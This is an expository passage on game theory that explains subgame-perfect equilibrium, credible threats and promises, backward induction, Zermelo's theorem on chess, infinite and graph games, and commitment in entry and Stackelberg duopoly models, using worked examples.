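Sometimes an equilibrium exists only if an indifferent player breaks the tie in a particular way. In an example from van Damme, Player 1 chooses a number *x* from 0 to 1. Player 2 sees *x* and then chooses a number *y* from 0 to 1. Player 1 gets *xy* and Player 2 gets (1 − *x*)*y*, as if Player 1 claimed a share of a pie and Player 2 then decided how large a pie to bake. If *x* is below 1, Player 2 does best by choosing *y* = 1. If *x* equals 1, Player 2 gets nothing whatever *y* is, and so is indifferent.

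In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Player 1 claims everything and Player 2 still bakes the whole pie. Player 2's own payoffs give no reason to do this, but no equilibrium would exist otherwise. If Player 2 planned a smaller pie in response to *x* = 1, Player 1 would rather claim slightly less than everything. Player 1 would then have no best response, because for any claim just below 1, a claim closer to 1 is better.

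### Promises

Promises can fail for the same reason as threats. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, and both may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding.

Evergreen State College's *Week 09 Strategic Moves Worksheet* puts numbers on a similar story. The hostage first decides whether to pay a ransom. The kidnapper then kills or releases the hostage, and a released hostage decides whether to report the crime. The ransom is worth 5 to the kidnapper and costs the hostage 2. The kidnapper loses 1 by killing and 2 if the hostage reports. The hostage loses 10 by dying and gains 1 by reporting. With the hostage's payoff first, the tree is:

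```
Hostage
 ├── pays ───── Kidnapper
 │               ├── kills ──────────────────── −12, 4
 │               └── releases ── Hostage
 │                                ├── reports ── −1, 3
 │                                └── is silent ─ −2, 5
 └── refuses ── Kidnapper
                 ├── kills ──────────────────── −10, −1
                 └── releases ── Hostage
                                  ├── reports ──  1, −2
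                                  └── is silent ─  0, 0
```

A released hostage gains by reporting the kidnapper, whether or not the hostage paid the ransom. The kidnapper therefore expects to lose 2 by releasing the hostage and only 1 by killing, and so kills in both cases. Since the hostage will die either way, the hostage does not pay. The subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs are −10 for the hostage and −1 for the kidnapper.

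If the hostage could make the promise of silence binding, the kidnapper would prefer to release the hostage. The hostage could then refuse to pay, because the threat to kill would no longer be credible, and both would end up with 0. Both players are worse off because the hostage will be free to break the promise later.

Nash equilibrium already rules out the hostage's promise. A promise that works has to be kept, so it lies on the equilibrium path, where the hostage could raise their expected payoff by breaking it. This reasoning doesn't apply to a threat that works, which never has to be carried out and so lies off the path.

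Still, in *Award ceremony speech*, Mäler credited Selten with excluding empty promises as well as empty threats, and excluding some promises does require the stronger condition. Suppose a wholesaler promises to pay the store 3 if it fights a newcomer. The store would then rather fight than accommodate, so the newcomer stays out and the wholesaler never has to pay. This is a Nash equilibrium. But after a price war the wholesaler would be better off keeping the money, so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the wholesaler doesn't pay and the store doesn't fight.

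### Silent threats and warnings

A threat can support an equilibrium without anyone stating it. The store's strategy includes an instruction to fight, and under one interpretation of strategies that Osborne describes, an unused instruction may be only what other players expect. A newcomer who stays out because they expect a price war fits (stay out, fight), even if the store's owner has never thought about competitors. The criticism then applies to the newcomer's belief, because the newcomer knows the store's payoffs and should see that the store would not fight.

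Schelling uses the word "threat" more narrowly. For him, a deterrent threat is a commitment to respond in a certain way if the other side makes a certain move, and the other side has to hear about it. Someone who fears such a threat can therefore gain by being impossible to reach.

Announcing the threat would not help the store in the entry game. Suppose the store can say "we will fight" before the newcomer decides, and the announcement neither changes the payoffs nor commits the store to fighting. The new tree contains two copies of the entry game, one after the announcement and one after silence. Each copy is a subgame, so the newcomer enters and the store accommodates in both. Rasmusen concludes that the newcomer would ignore the announcement. To change the result, the store would need an earlier move that removed its later options or changed their payoffs.

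The same words can also be a warning of what the store would do anyway. Suppose the store has a warehouse full of stock that it would need to clear quickly if a rival opened, so its payoff after entry is 3 if it cuts prices and 2 if it keeps them up. Now (stay out, fight) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The newcomer stays out, as in the equilibrium that Selten rejected, but here the store really would cut prices after entry. With complete information, the newcomer can tell a warning from a bluff by looking at the payoffs. If the newcomer doesn't know the store's payoffs, words alone may not help, because a store that would rather accommodate also has good reason to say it will fight.

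### The case for the requirement

Van Damme reconstructs Selten's argument as a test of whether an agreement enforces itself. It isn't enough that nobody gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. The expectation that the others will keep it must also be reasonable. In the entry game, the argument depends on three premises:

1. The tree is complete. The payoffs include everything the players care about, and the moves include every way in which they can bind themselves.
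2. A player who has to move chooses whatever is best for them from that point on.
3. The other players foresee this.

If all three are true, the newcomer should enter.

The assumption that players choose well is weak in the store's case, because the store makes only one decision and has no later choices to predict. It is stronger in longer games. In Osborne's example from the previous section, Player 1 should choose D because Player 2 would answer C with E. But Player 2 moves only if Player 1 has chosen C, and must then count on Player 1, who has apparently just chosen badly, to choose well at the last move. Van Damme calls this an assumption of "persistent" rationality and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern had already questioned it in 1944.

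The foresight premise is stronger than the entry game needs. The newcomer gains by entering whenever it thinks a fight is less likely than peace. But suppose a price war would bankrupt the newcomer and give it −100 instead of 0. Entering is then better than staying out only if

2(1 − *q*) − 100*q* > 1,

which means that *q* must be below 1/102. The newcomer now has to be more than 99 per cent sure that the store will accommodate. The subgame-perfect equilibrium is the same in both versions, because it treats the store's good sense as certain. A cautious newcomer could accept everything Selten said about the store and still stay out of the second market.

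Rasmusen also argues that the store is willing to plan a price war only because the probability of entry is exactly zero. If there is any chance that the newcomer will enter by mistake, the store would do better to plan to accommodate.

### The angry store

One objection is that real people do carry out costly threats. An owner whose family has run the only store in town for decades might start a price war out of anger and consider the losses worthwhile.

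The standard reply is that the anger belongs in the payoffs, like the guilt in the prisoner's dilemma. If the owner prefers punishing the newcomer to the profit from peace, the owner's payoff from fighting should be more than 2, say 3. In this new game the threat is credible, and subgame perfection does not exclude it. Rasmusen treats lawsuits the same way, listing non-monetary payoffs from going to trial among the reasons a plaintiff's costly threat might be credible. In the earlier example, a plaintiff who values a day in court at 5 would gain 1 from a trial instead of losing 4.

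The reply is correct, given what payoffs mean, but it makes the theory harder to test. An analyst who is allowed to infer the store's preferences from the fight can explain any price war. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, raises a related worry about theories in which culture shapes what people want. Under such a theory, one could "solve" poverty by teaching the poor to love it. Myerson says that economists therefore find it more useful to assume that people are selfish and materialistic, though nobody can deny that society influences tastes.

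An analyst can keep the theory testable by measuring the owner's anger first and then holding it fixed. If an owner's past behaviour shows that revenge is worth 3 to them, they should fight when fighting costs 2 in profit and give in when it costs 4. If they fight in both cases, either the measurement or the theory is wrong.

Some kinds of anger are still difficult to include in the payoffs. Each ending corresponds to one complete sequence of moves, so its payoffs can reflect the owner's resentment at what the newcomer did, but not what the owner had expected the newcomer to do. The same new shop might enrage an owner who had expected no competition and hardly bother one who had expected it, but an ordinary game tree gives both owners the same payoff.

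Selten himself did not expect the theory to describe people accurately. Moldovanu and Ockenfels (2016) report in *The ideas of Reinhard Selten* that he called himself a "methodological dualist". He thought that game theory was an account of ideal rationality and that actual behaviour needed a separate theory based on experiments.

### Selten's problem in 1965

Those experiments also led Selten to subgame perfection. In *Biographical*, he recalls running laboratory games in the early 1960s about an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, in which demand had inertia. Customers in such a market are slow to change their habits, so the price a firm sets today also affects its later sales. The full game was too difficult to analyse, but he solved a simplified version and found an equilibrium that seemed natural.

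Selten then noticed that the game had many other equilibria. A strategy in such a game has to specify what the firm would charge after every possible history of prices, including histories that never occur, so it can include many price cuts that no firm would actually make. Selten defined subgame perfection to describe what was special about his own solution. The paper was published in German in two parts. According to the titles listed by Academia Europaea, the first part determined the equilibrium prices and the second examined their properties.

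Selten said his master's and doctoral theses had prepared him to see the problem. Both dealt with extensive-form games at a time when few people worked on them. Schelling's book was another influence. Myerson points to a 1964 paper in which Selten observed that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit to threats and promises, and that the usual theory of cooperative games had assumed these questions away. Selten made a similar remark in the 1965 paper.

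In 1965 Selten called his equilibria "perfect". He soon realised that they could still include unreasonable choices in parts of the tree that play does not reach, and in 1975 he proposed a stricter definition in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He described his earlier use of "perfect" as premature, applied the word to the new concept and renamed the old one "subgame perfect". Every equilibrium that is perfect in the 1975 sense is also subgame-perfect, but the reverse is not true. The older usage persisted, and Rasmusen, writing thirty years later, notes that economists usually leave off the word "subgame".

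## Backward induction and how equilibria are found

Solving the entry game backwards takes two steps, one for each decision. Backward induction extends this to any finite tree with perfect information:

1. Find a node whose branches all lead directly to endings.
2. If a player moves there, choose the branch with the highest payoff for that player and record the choice. If chance moves there, average the payoffs, weighting each branch by its probability.
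3. Turn the node into an ending with the payoffs from step 2, and delete everything after it.
4. Repeat until the root has become an ending.

The recorded choices make up the players' strategies, and the payoffs at the root are the ones the players can expect.

### A worked example with a tie

In this longer version of the entry game, a newcomer that meets no resistance can stay small or expand, and the length of a price war is random.

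```
Newcomer
 ├── stays out ─────────────────────────────── 1, 5
 └── enters ── Store
                ├── accommodates ── Newcomer
                │                    ├── stays small ─── 2, 3
                │                    └── expands ─────── 3, 2
                └── fights ── Chance
                               ├── short war (1/2) ── −2, 4
                               └── long war (1/2) ───  0, 0
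```

If the store accommodates, the newcomer expands, because expanding gives it 3 and staying small gives it 2. We can therefore replace the newcomer's node with an ending that gives the newcomer 3 and the store 2. We replace the chance node with an ending that has the average payoffs of the two wars, −1 for the newcomer and 2 for the store. The store would get 3 if it accommodated and the newcomer stayed small, but it can foresee the expansion, so it expects only 2 from accommodating, the same as from fighting.

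The algorithm can break this tie either way. The newcomer gets 1 by staying out. If the store would accommodate, entering is worth 3, so the newcomer enters. If the store would fight, entering is worth −1, so the newcomer stays out. The game therefore has two pure subgame-perfect equilibria. The store is indifferent when its turn comes, but it gets 2 in the first equilibrium and 5 in the second. The store can also randomise in equilibrium. If it fights with probability *q*, entering is worth 3(1 − *q*) − *q* = 3 − 4*q* to the newcomer, who enters when *q* is below 1/2 and stays out when *q* is above 1/2.

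Ties can multiply the equilibria quickly. In an example from Osborne, Player 1 chooses C, D or E, and Player 2 sees the choice and picks one of two replies:

| Player 1's move | Player 2's first option | Player 2's second option |
|---|---|---|
| C | F: 3, 0 | G: 1, 0 |
| D | H: 1, 1 | I: 2, 1 |
| E | J: 2, 2 | K: 1, 3 |

Player 2 is indifferent after C and after D, and chooses K after E, so Player 2 has four possible plans. If the plan includes F, Player 1 chooses C and gets 3 whatever Player 2 would do after D, which gives two equilibria. If the plan includes G and I, Player 1 chooses D, which gives one more. If it includes G and H, all three moves give Player 1 a payoff of 1, which gives another three equilibria, for a total of six.

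Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, proved that running the algorithm once for every way of breaking the ties finds exactly the pure subgame-perfect equilibria. They also showed that there is exactly one if no player, when making a decision, is indifferent between any two endings that are still possible. Their trees have no chance moves, and the second result depends on this. In the worked example, neither player has the same payoff at any two endings, yet the store faces a tie once the algorithm averages its payoffs from the two wars.

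### Why a pure equilibrium always exists

Every finite game with perfect information has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. The proof is by induction on the length of the game tree. In a tree with a single decision, the player has finitely many options, so at least one is best. In a longer tree, each branch from the root leads to a shorter tree, which has a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium by the induction hypothesis. If play after the first move follows these equilibria, and the player at the root chooses the branch that gives them the highest payoff, the result is a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game.

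By assumption, the combined strategies are in equilibrium in every subgame below the root, so only the whole game remains to be checked. The player at the root cannot gain by changing the first move, later moves, or both, because their later moves are already a best response to everyone else's in every branch, and the first move is the best one given what follows. The other players can affect only the subgame that play reaches, where their strategies are already best responses. If chance moves at the root, nobody has a first move to change, and the same reasoning applies to each branch.

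With perfect information, each player sees the earlier moves before choosing, so players gain nothing by being unpredictable, unlike in matching pennies.

### What Zermelo and Kuhn proved

Textbooks often attribute both the method and the existence result to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 article on chess. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated the article and found that Zermelo asked different questions and did not use backward induction.

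Zermelo studied two-player games with opposed interests, no chance moves and finitely many positions. He ignored the chess rules that stop a game from going on forever, and counted infinite play as a draw. He first defined a winning position mathematically, as one from which the player can win however the opponent plays. A player without a winning position may still be able to postpone defeat forever. If not, the opponent can force a win. This is the source of what is now called Zermelo's theorem, which leaves three possibilities for chess: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

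Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He claimed that it never takes more moves than there are positions. He argued that otherwise some position would occur twice, and the winner could win sooner by playing the first time as they had the second. In 1927 the Hungarian mathematician Dénes König pointed out a gap in this argument: the opponent might not respond the same way both times. László Kalmár closed the gap in a paper of 1928–29 by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without any position appearing twice, even in games with infinitely many positions. Kalmár also gave a clear general statement of the three-way theorem. A chronology of game theory from UCLA (2017) credits him with its first proof, on the grounds that Zermelo's article did not contain one.

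According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. In 1953, Kuhn extended the method from two opponents to any number of players with any payoffs. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) explains that Kuhn used backward induction to construct a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, a term Selten defined in 1965, because backward induction makes every choice optimal from that point on.

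In chess, backward induction labels each ending 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. Working back from the endings, White chooses the move with the highest label and Black the move with the lowest. The label that reaches the root shows whether White can force a win, Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. Ties between moves are common, but they don't change this label. Apt and Simon show that if every tie for one player is also a tie for everyone else, as it is when one side's gain is the other's loss, all the subgame-perfect equilibria give the same payoffs.

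Backward induction works on chess only if every game ends. *On Zermelo's theorem* (2016) treats chess as finite because a finite number of pieces on a finite board can form only finitely many positions, and the modern rules declare a draw if a position recurs often enough. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, shows that such a rule does not change the solution. A likely reason is Kalmár's result that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position, so the rule never takes the win away.

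### Simultaneous moves

When players move at the same time, each player's best action can depend on what the others do, so backward induction has to work with whole subgames. It starts with the subgames that contain no smaller ones and finds a Nash equilibrium of each. It then replaces each subgame with its equilibrium payoffs and repeats the process on the smaller tree.

Suppose that after entry, the newcomer and the store choose at the same time whether to stock groceries or clothes. They do badly if they stock the same thing:

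| | Store: groceries | Store: clothes |
|---|---|---|
| **Newcomer: groceries** | −1, −1 | 3, 2 |
| **Newcomer: clothes** | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

This subgame has three Nash equilibria. In two of them the firms stock different goods, and the newcomer gets 3 or 2. In the third, each firm chooses groceries with probability 4/7 and expects a payoff of 5/7. Since staying out is worth 1, the newcomer enters if it expects either of the first two equilibria and stays out if it expects the third. The whole game therefore has three subgame-perfect equilibria, and finding them all requires repeating backward induction for each equilibrium of the subgame.

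*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives this procedure and adds that a game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium if any of its subgames has no Nash equilibrium. This would happen if matching pennies were a subgame and the players could not randomise.

Game theorists used the procedure for decades before anyone proved that it worked in general. Kaminski (2019), in *Generalized Backward Induction*, calls it a "folk algorithm" and points to a gap in the usual justification. Subgame perfection is defined on the subgames of the original tree, but the algorithm replaces a subgame with payoffs and then solves the shortened game, which is not one of those subgames. Kaminski closed the gap by proving that a set of strategies is subgame-perfect exactly when its choices inside a subgame are subgame-perfect there and its remaining choices are subgame-perfect in the shortened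 game.

The procedure therefore finds all the subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies, even if players have infinitely many options or the game never ends. It also finds all those in behaviour strategies that meet two conditions. Each player must randomise over only finitely many actions at each information set, and must randomise only finitely many times along any path consistent with their strategy. Only finitely many outcomes then have positive probability, so expected payoffs are finite sums. Kaminski leaves open whether the result holds without these conditions.

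The proof also shows that when a subgame contains smaller subgames, the payoffs that replace it must come from a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A common description of the method allows any Nash equilibrium. Suppose the original entry game is part of a larger game. The entry game has a Nash equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out, so someone following that description could replace the entire entry game with the payoffs 1 and 5. This would bring back the threat that Selten's definition excludes.

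The method can remove many separate subgames in one step. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) presents it as a computer program that groups subgames by their height in the tree, tests each combination of choices in a group and discards any that is not an equilibrium. But if a game has no subgame smaller than itself, there is nothing to remove. This was true of the game with the newcomer who applied for a bank loan, and it is usually true of poker. An infinitely repeated game has the opposite problem, with many subgames that are each as long as the whole game.

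### Checking one action at a time

An analyst who already has a candidate equilibrium can test it with the one-deviation principle. In a finite game with perfect information, a set of strategies is subgame-perfect if and only if no player can gain by changing the action at a single decision point and then returning to the original plan. This must hold at every decision point, including those that play never reaches. In the two-town game, the store has 16 plans, so checking one against every alternative would take 15 comparisons for the whole game, and more for the smaller subgames. The principle reduces this to four comparisons, one for each of the store's decision points.

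In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing a single action, because that would be a profitable change of plan in a subgame. For the converse, suppose no player can gain by changing a single action at any point, but in some subgame a player could gain by changing several. At least one of the changed actions has no other changes after it. From that point on, the new plan differs from the old one only in that action, so the change does not help. The player can therefore undo it without losing anything, then undo the remaining changes in the same way, working backwards, until the old plan is restored. Since no step lowered the player's payoff, the new plan cannot have been better than the old one.

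*Dynamic Programming for Pure-Strategy Subgame Perfection in an Arbitrary Game* (2023) states two conditions on the values that backward induction assigns to nodes. Each choice must be the best one given the values of the nodes that could come next, and each node must take its value from the node chosen next. In a finite game with perfect information, the two conditions are jointly equivalent to subgame perfection.

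The proof depends on there being a last change to undo. Suppose a single player decides every day whether to stop. Stopping on any day pays 0, and never stopping pays 1. Changing the action on a single day does not improve the plan "always stop", because a player who continues today and stops tomorrow still gets 0. The only improvement is to continue forever, which changes infinitely many actions, so there is no last change to undo.

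With discounting, the principle holds again because the distant future counts for less and less. Suppose infinitely many changes to a plan would raise a player's payoff by 0.1. If everything after some distant day affects the payoff by less than 0.1, the player could return to the original plan on that day and still gain. But then finitely many changes would be profitable, which the proof has already ruled out. Discounted bargaining relies on this version of the principle.

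Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, found a related problem in games that are finite but extremely long. They argue that people cannot tell a billion one-dollar bills from a billion and one, and they use a number system in which some whole numbers are so large that adding 1 makes no noticeable difference. If *N* is one of these numbers, nobody can distinguish *t*/*N* from (*t* + 1)/*N*, although everyone can distinguish 0 from 1. A player might therefore be indifferent to each step in a long series of changes but care a lot about the total. In this framework, backward induction is reliable only under an extra condition that excludes such preferences. The framework also produces new subgame-perfect equilibria in some long games where the standard answer seems counterintuitive. These equilibria depend on how the players perceive time and payoffs, so they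 come from a different model of the games and do not show that the usual calculation is wrong.

### The cost of a large tree

Backward induction processes each branch once, so the time it takes is proportional to the size of the tree. The tree grows exponentially with the length of the game, since *b* options at each of *n* moves give *b*ⁿ endings. Selten's game with twenty towns has 3²⁰ endings, or about 3.5 billion. A computer that processed a billion endings a second would finish in under four seconds, but forty towns would take almost 400 years.

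Backward induction can save work by treating identical subgames together. In Kaminski's example, Alice picks a whole number from 1 to 10, and then she and Bob take turns picking a whole number that is 1 to 10 higher than the last one. Whoever first reaches 100 or more wins. The tree is enormous, with 512 ways to reach the number 10 alone, but the rest of the game depends only on the current number and whose turn it is. A player who faces any number from 90 to 99 can win at once. Whoever picks 89 can therefore win, because the opponent must then pick one of those numbers. By the same reasoning, a player can win by picking 78, 67, 56, 45, 34, 23, 12 or 1, so Alice can win by starting with 1.

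A search can also skip branches that cannot affect the answer. Suppose White has found a move that secures a draw and is considering another. Once the search finds one winning reply for Black, it can reject the new move without examining Black's other replies. This technique is called alpha-beta pruning, and game programs rely heavily on it.

These savings have made it possible to solve some well-known board games. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers (English draughts) in 2007 and showed that perfect play leads to a draw. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites their work as giving a perfect strategy that a computer can play. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) proved by computer that Othello is also a draw. Othello has about 10⁵⁸ possible game records but only about 10²⁸ positions, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Computers have solved every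 chess position with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from checkmate, but nobody has proved which of the three cases in Zermelo's theorem holds for the starting position.

Solving a game from its starting position can require less than finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Takizawa gives a sequence of perfect moves and shows that if either side departs from it, the program can take over for the other side and at least draw. This establishes that perfect play ends in a draw and gives each side a way to secure one. A subgame-perfect equilibrium would also specify the best move in every other position, including those that a player reaches only through their own mistakes. A strategy that only guarantees a draw might miss a win after the opponent blunders, while a subgame-perfect strategy would take it.

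The effort of analysis also affects people who play against a clock. Suppose a player checks one possible reply per minute and has fewer minutes than there are replies. Seven points out that a move may then be best even though the player has no time to confirm it. In his model, thinking uses up only the mover's time but lets both sides prepare. In one example, an attack worth 1 becomes available after two periods of thought, but if the attacker waits for a third, the opponent can find a defence. Backward induction over both the moves and the thinking time shows that the attacker should think for two periods and then attack. This calculation assumes that both players can see how well prepared each of them is. If preparation were private, the game would no longer have perfect information.

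### Infinitely many options

The existence proof uses the fact that a player with finitely many options always has a best one. In Osborne's simplest example of how this can fail, a single player chooses a number less than 1 and receives that number as a payoff. For any choice there is a larger number still below 1, so the player has no best option and the game has no equilibrium of any kind.

The problem disappears if the player can also choose exactly 1. More generally, a game with perfect information, finitely many moves and no chance events has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each player's set of options is bounded and includes its limit points, and if small changes in the moves cause only small changes in the payoffs. Even then, an equilibrium may depend on how an indifferent player breaks a tie, as with van Damme's pie.

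Kaminski solves a political example of this kind. An agenda setter proposes a policy between 0 and 3, and a legislator either accepts it or keeps the current policy of 3. The setter wants the policy as close as possible to 0, and the legislator wants it as close as possible to 2. The legislator therefore prefers any proposal between 1 and 3 to the current policy, and is indifferent between 1 and the current policy. In equilibrium, the setter proposes 1 and the legislator accepts. If the legislator planned to reject 1, the setter would have no best proposal.

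Limiting the number of possible results can also ensure that an equilibrium exists. *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) studies games in which every play eventually ends but players may have infinitely many options. Some of these games have no subgame-perfect equilibrium, but one always exists if there are two players with opposed interests and only two or three possible results, such as win, lose and draw. With at most three payoffs, a player can't keep finding slightly better options.

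### Games that never end

Backward induction has no starting point in a game that never ends. Computer scientists use such games to model programs and protocols that are meant to run indefinitely. The players move a token around a graph, a set of points joined by arrows, and whoever controls the current point chooses the next arrow. The payoff depends on the entire infinite path. In a mean-payoff game, for example, every arrow carries a reward for each player, and a player's payoff is their long-run average reward.

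As with "always stop", some strategy profiles in these games pass every single-action check but are not subgame-perfect. *The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) discusses weak subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain in any subgame by changing finitely many actions. By the same undoing argument as before, a profile is a weak equilibrium exactly when it passes every single-action check. If payoffs depend only on what happens in the long run, a weak equilibrium always exists, while a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not.

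Researchers have also found a partial substitute for backward induction. Suppose a token starts at point *a*, where Player 1 can leave it or move it to *b*. At *b*, Player 2 can leave it or move it to *c*, where it remains. Both players get 1 if the token reaches *c* and 0 otherwise. Leaving the token in place forever is a Nash equilibrium for both players, since Player 1 gains nothing by moving it to *b* if Player 2 will not move it to *c*. But Player 2's plan is not credible, because Player 2 would rather move the token to *c* once it reaches *b*.

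The substitute, called the negotiation function, labels each point with the lowest payoff that the player who controls it should accept there. It starts with no demands at all and raises them in rounds:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Round 2** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first round, Player 2 can guarantee 1 from *b* by moving to *c*. Player 1 can guarantee only 0 from *a*, because Player 2 might stay at *b*. In the second round, Player 1 can rely on Player 2 to move on from *b*, because Player 2 will insist on a payoff of 1 there, so the label at *a* rises to 1. The labels do not change after that. In a broad class of games, the first-round labels identify the paths that Nash equilibria can produce, and the final labels identify those that subgame-perfect equilibria can produce. Staying at *a* forever is consistent with the first-round labels but not with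 the final ones.

Brice's thesis, *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2025), uses this tool to study how hard it is to decide whether a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives every player a payoff within a chosen range. For mean-payoff games the problem is NP-complete, so a computer can quickly check a suitable proof of a "yes" answer, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every case. For energy games, where players must keep a running balance from falling below zero, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every game. The 2026 paper shows that the corresponding problem for weak equilibria in mean-payoff games is also NP-complete, so in this respect the weaker concept is no easier to work with.

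Whether equilibria always exist in mean-payoff games is still partly an open question. János Flesch and colleagues have conjectured that if players can randomise, every such game has an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no one can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by changing their strategy in any subgame. Brice gives a shorter proof that weak equilibria always exist in these games and suggests that the same techniques could help settle the conjecture.

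## Commitments that make threats credible

In the entry game, the store ends up with 2 because the newcomer knows the store will accommodate. If the store had no way to accommodate, the newcomer would expect a price war and stay out, and the store would get 5. The store can therefore gain by losing an option, because the newcomer takes the store's options into account. Someone deciding alone could never gain this way, because they could ignore any option they did not want.

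Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He called binding oneself "commitment", which here means making an earlier, observable move that removes a player's later options or changes what they are worth. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. He then spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw it at work.

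### Adding a commitment to the entry game

Rasmusen describes two ways to allow for commitment. An analyst can accept equilibria that are not subgame-perfect, or can add the commitment to the tree as an earlier move. Rasmusen prefers the second because the tree then shows which actions the players can commit to.

Suppose that, before the newcomer decides, the store can sign a contract to pay a third party a penalty *c* if it accommodates. Signing costs *k*, and the newcomer sees whether the store has signed. With the newcomer's payoff first, the tree is:

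```
Store
 ├── does not sign ── Newcomer
 │                     ├── stays out ──────────── 1, 5
 │                     └── enters ── Store
 │                                    ├── accommodates ── 2, 2
 │                                    └── fights ──────── 0, 0
 └── signs ────────── Newcomer
                       ├── stays out ──────────── 1, 5 − k
                       └── enters ── Store
                                      ├── accommodates ── 2, 2 − k − c
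                                      └── fights ──────── 0, −k
```

If the store does not sign the contract, it plays the original game and gets 2. If it signs and the newcomer enters, the store gets −*k* from fighting and 2 − *k* − *c* from not fighting, where *k* is the price of the contract and *c* is the penalty. It therefore fights if *c* is more than 2, so the newcomer stays out and the store gets 5 − *k* without paying the penalty. If *c* is less than 2, the store would rather pay the penalty than fight, so the newcomer enters and the contract is useless. If *c* is exactly 2, the store is indifferent and either result is possible. The store will pay up to 3 for a contract with a penalty above 2.

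The fee *k* does not make the threat credible, because the store has paid it whether or not it fights. A cost paid in advance helps only if it removes a cost that the player would otherwise face when carrying out the threat. The plaintiff in the earlier example had an empty threat to sue, because a trial would cost 10 and win only 6 on average. Rasmusen shows that the threat becomes credible if the plaintiff pays the lawyer the 10 in advance, with no refund, because going to trial then costs nothing more and is still worth 6. The defendant, who would lose 106 at trial, will settle for anything less. But if the defendant has also paid its own lawyers their 100 in advance, it will settle for no more than 6, which does not cover the plaintiff's fees. Rasmusen suggests that this may be one reason why large companies keep lawyers on salary.

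### Moving first in a duopoly

A player can also commit by acting first. Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this in 1934 for a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Suppose two firms make the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output, or zero if they produce more than 12. If the firms produce *q*₁ and *q*₂, Firm 2's profit is *q*₂(12 − *q*₁ − *q*₂), which is highest when

*q*₂ = (12 − *q*₁)/2.

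If the firms choose simultaneously, each output must be a best response to the other. Both firms produce 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

If Firm 1 chooses first and Firm 2 sees its choice, Firm 1 can use the formula to predict Firm 2's output. Firm 1's profit is then *q*₁(12 − *q*₁)/2, which is highest when *q*₁ is 6. Firm 2 responds with 3, the price falls to 3, and the profits are 18 and 9. Firm 2 earns less than in the simultaneous game, even though it knows more. It would be better off if it could not see Firm 1's output and Firm 1 knew this.

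The sequential game has other Nash equilibria. Suppose Firm 2 plans to produce 4 units if Firm 1 produces 4, and to flood the market with 12 if Firm 1 produces anything else. Firm 1 then earns 16 from producing 4 and nothing from any other output, so it produces 4. Firm 2's plan is also a best response, because producing 4 maximizes its profit when Firm 1 produces 4, and it never has to flood the market. If Firm 2 instead threatens to flood the market unless Firm 1 produces nothing, there is an equilibrium in which Firm 2 earns the full monopoly profit of 36.

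Subgame perfection rules out both equilibria. Every output of Firm 1 starts a subgame in which only Firm 2 moves. After an output of 6, Firm 2 earns nothing by flooding the market and 9 by producing 3. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, Firm 2 must follow the formula after every output, so Firm 1 chooses 6.

Firm 1's advantage depends on its being unable to change its output. Once Firm 2 has chosen 3 units, Firm 1 would like to cut its output to 4.5, which would raise its profit from 18 to 20.25. If Firm 1 could secretly change its output while Firm 2 was choosing, Firm 2 would stop treating the 6 units as fixed, and both firms would return to producing 4 units each.

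A leader can benefit from even a limited commitment. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders who can commit only to a set of actions. If these sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, the leader's payoff lies between its payoffs with no commitment and with full commitment. Suppose Firm 1 can commit only to producing at least 5, and the firms then choose simultaneously. Firm 1 produces 5 and Firm 2 produces 3.5, which gives Firm 1 a profit of 17.5.

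If both firms try to lead, and each commits to 6 without knowing that the other has done so, the price is zero and neither earns anything. Schelling imagines two bargainers who send binding offers by post. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving them bound to offers that cannot both be met. Dutta (2023) models this kind of contest in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, where players can commit because backing down from a demand lowers their payoff.

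### Capacity as a deterrent

A factory is a natural form of commitment, because a firm cannot quickly undo it. Selten pointed out that models often have firms choose capacity before price, even though nothing stops a firm from setting its price first. They use this order because capacity changes more slowly. A capacity decision might take two years to have any effect, while a new price might take a day.

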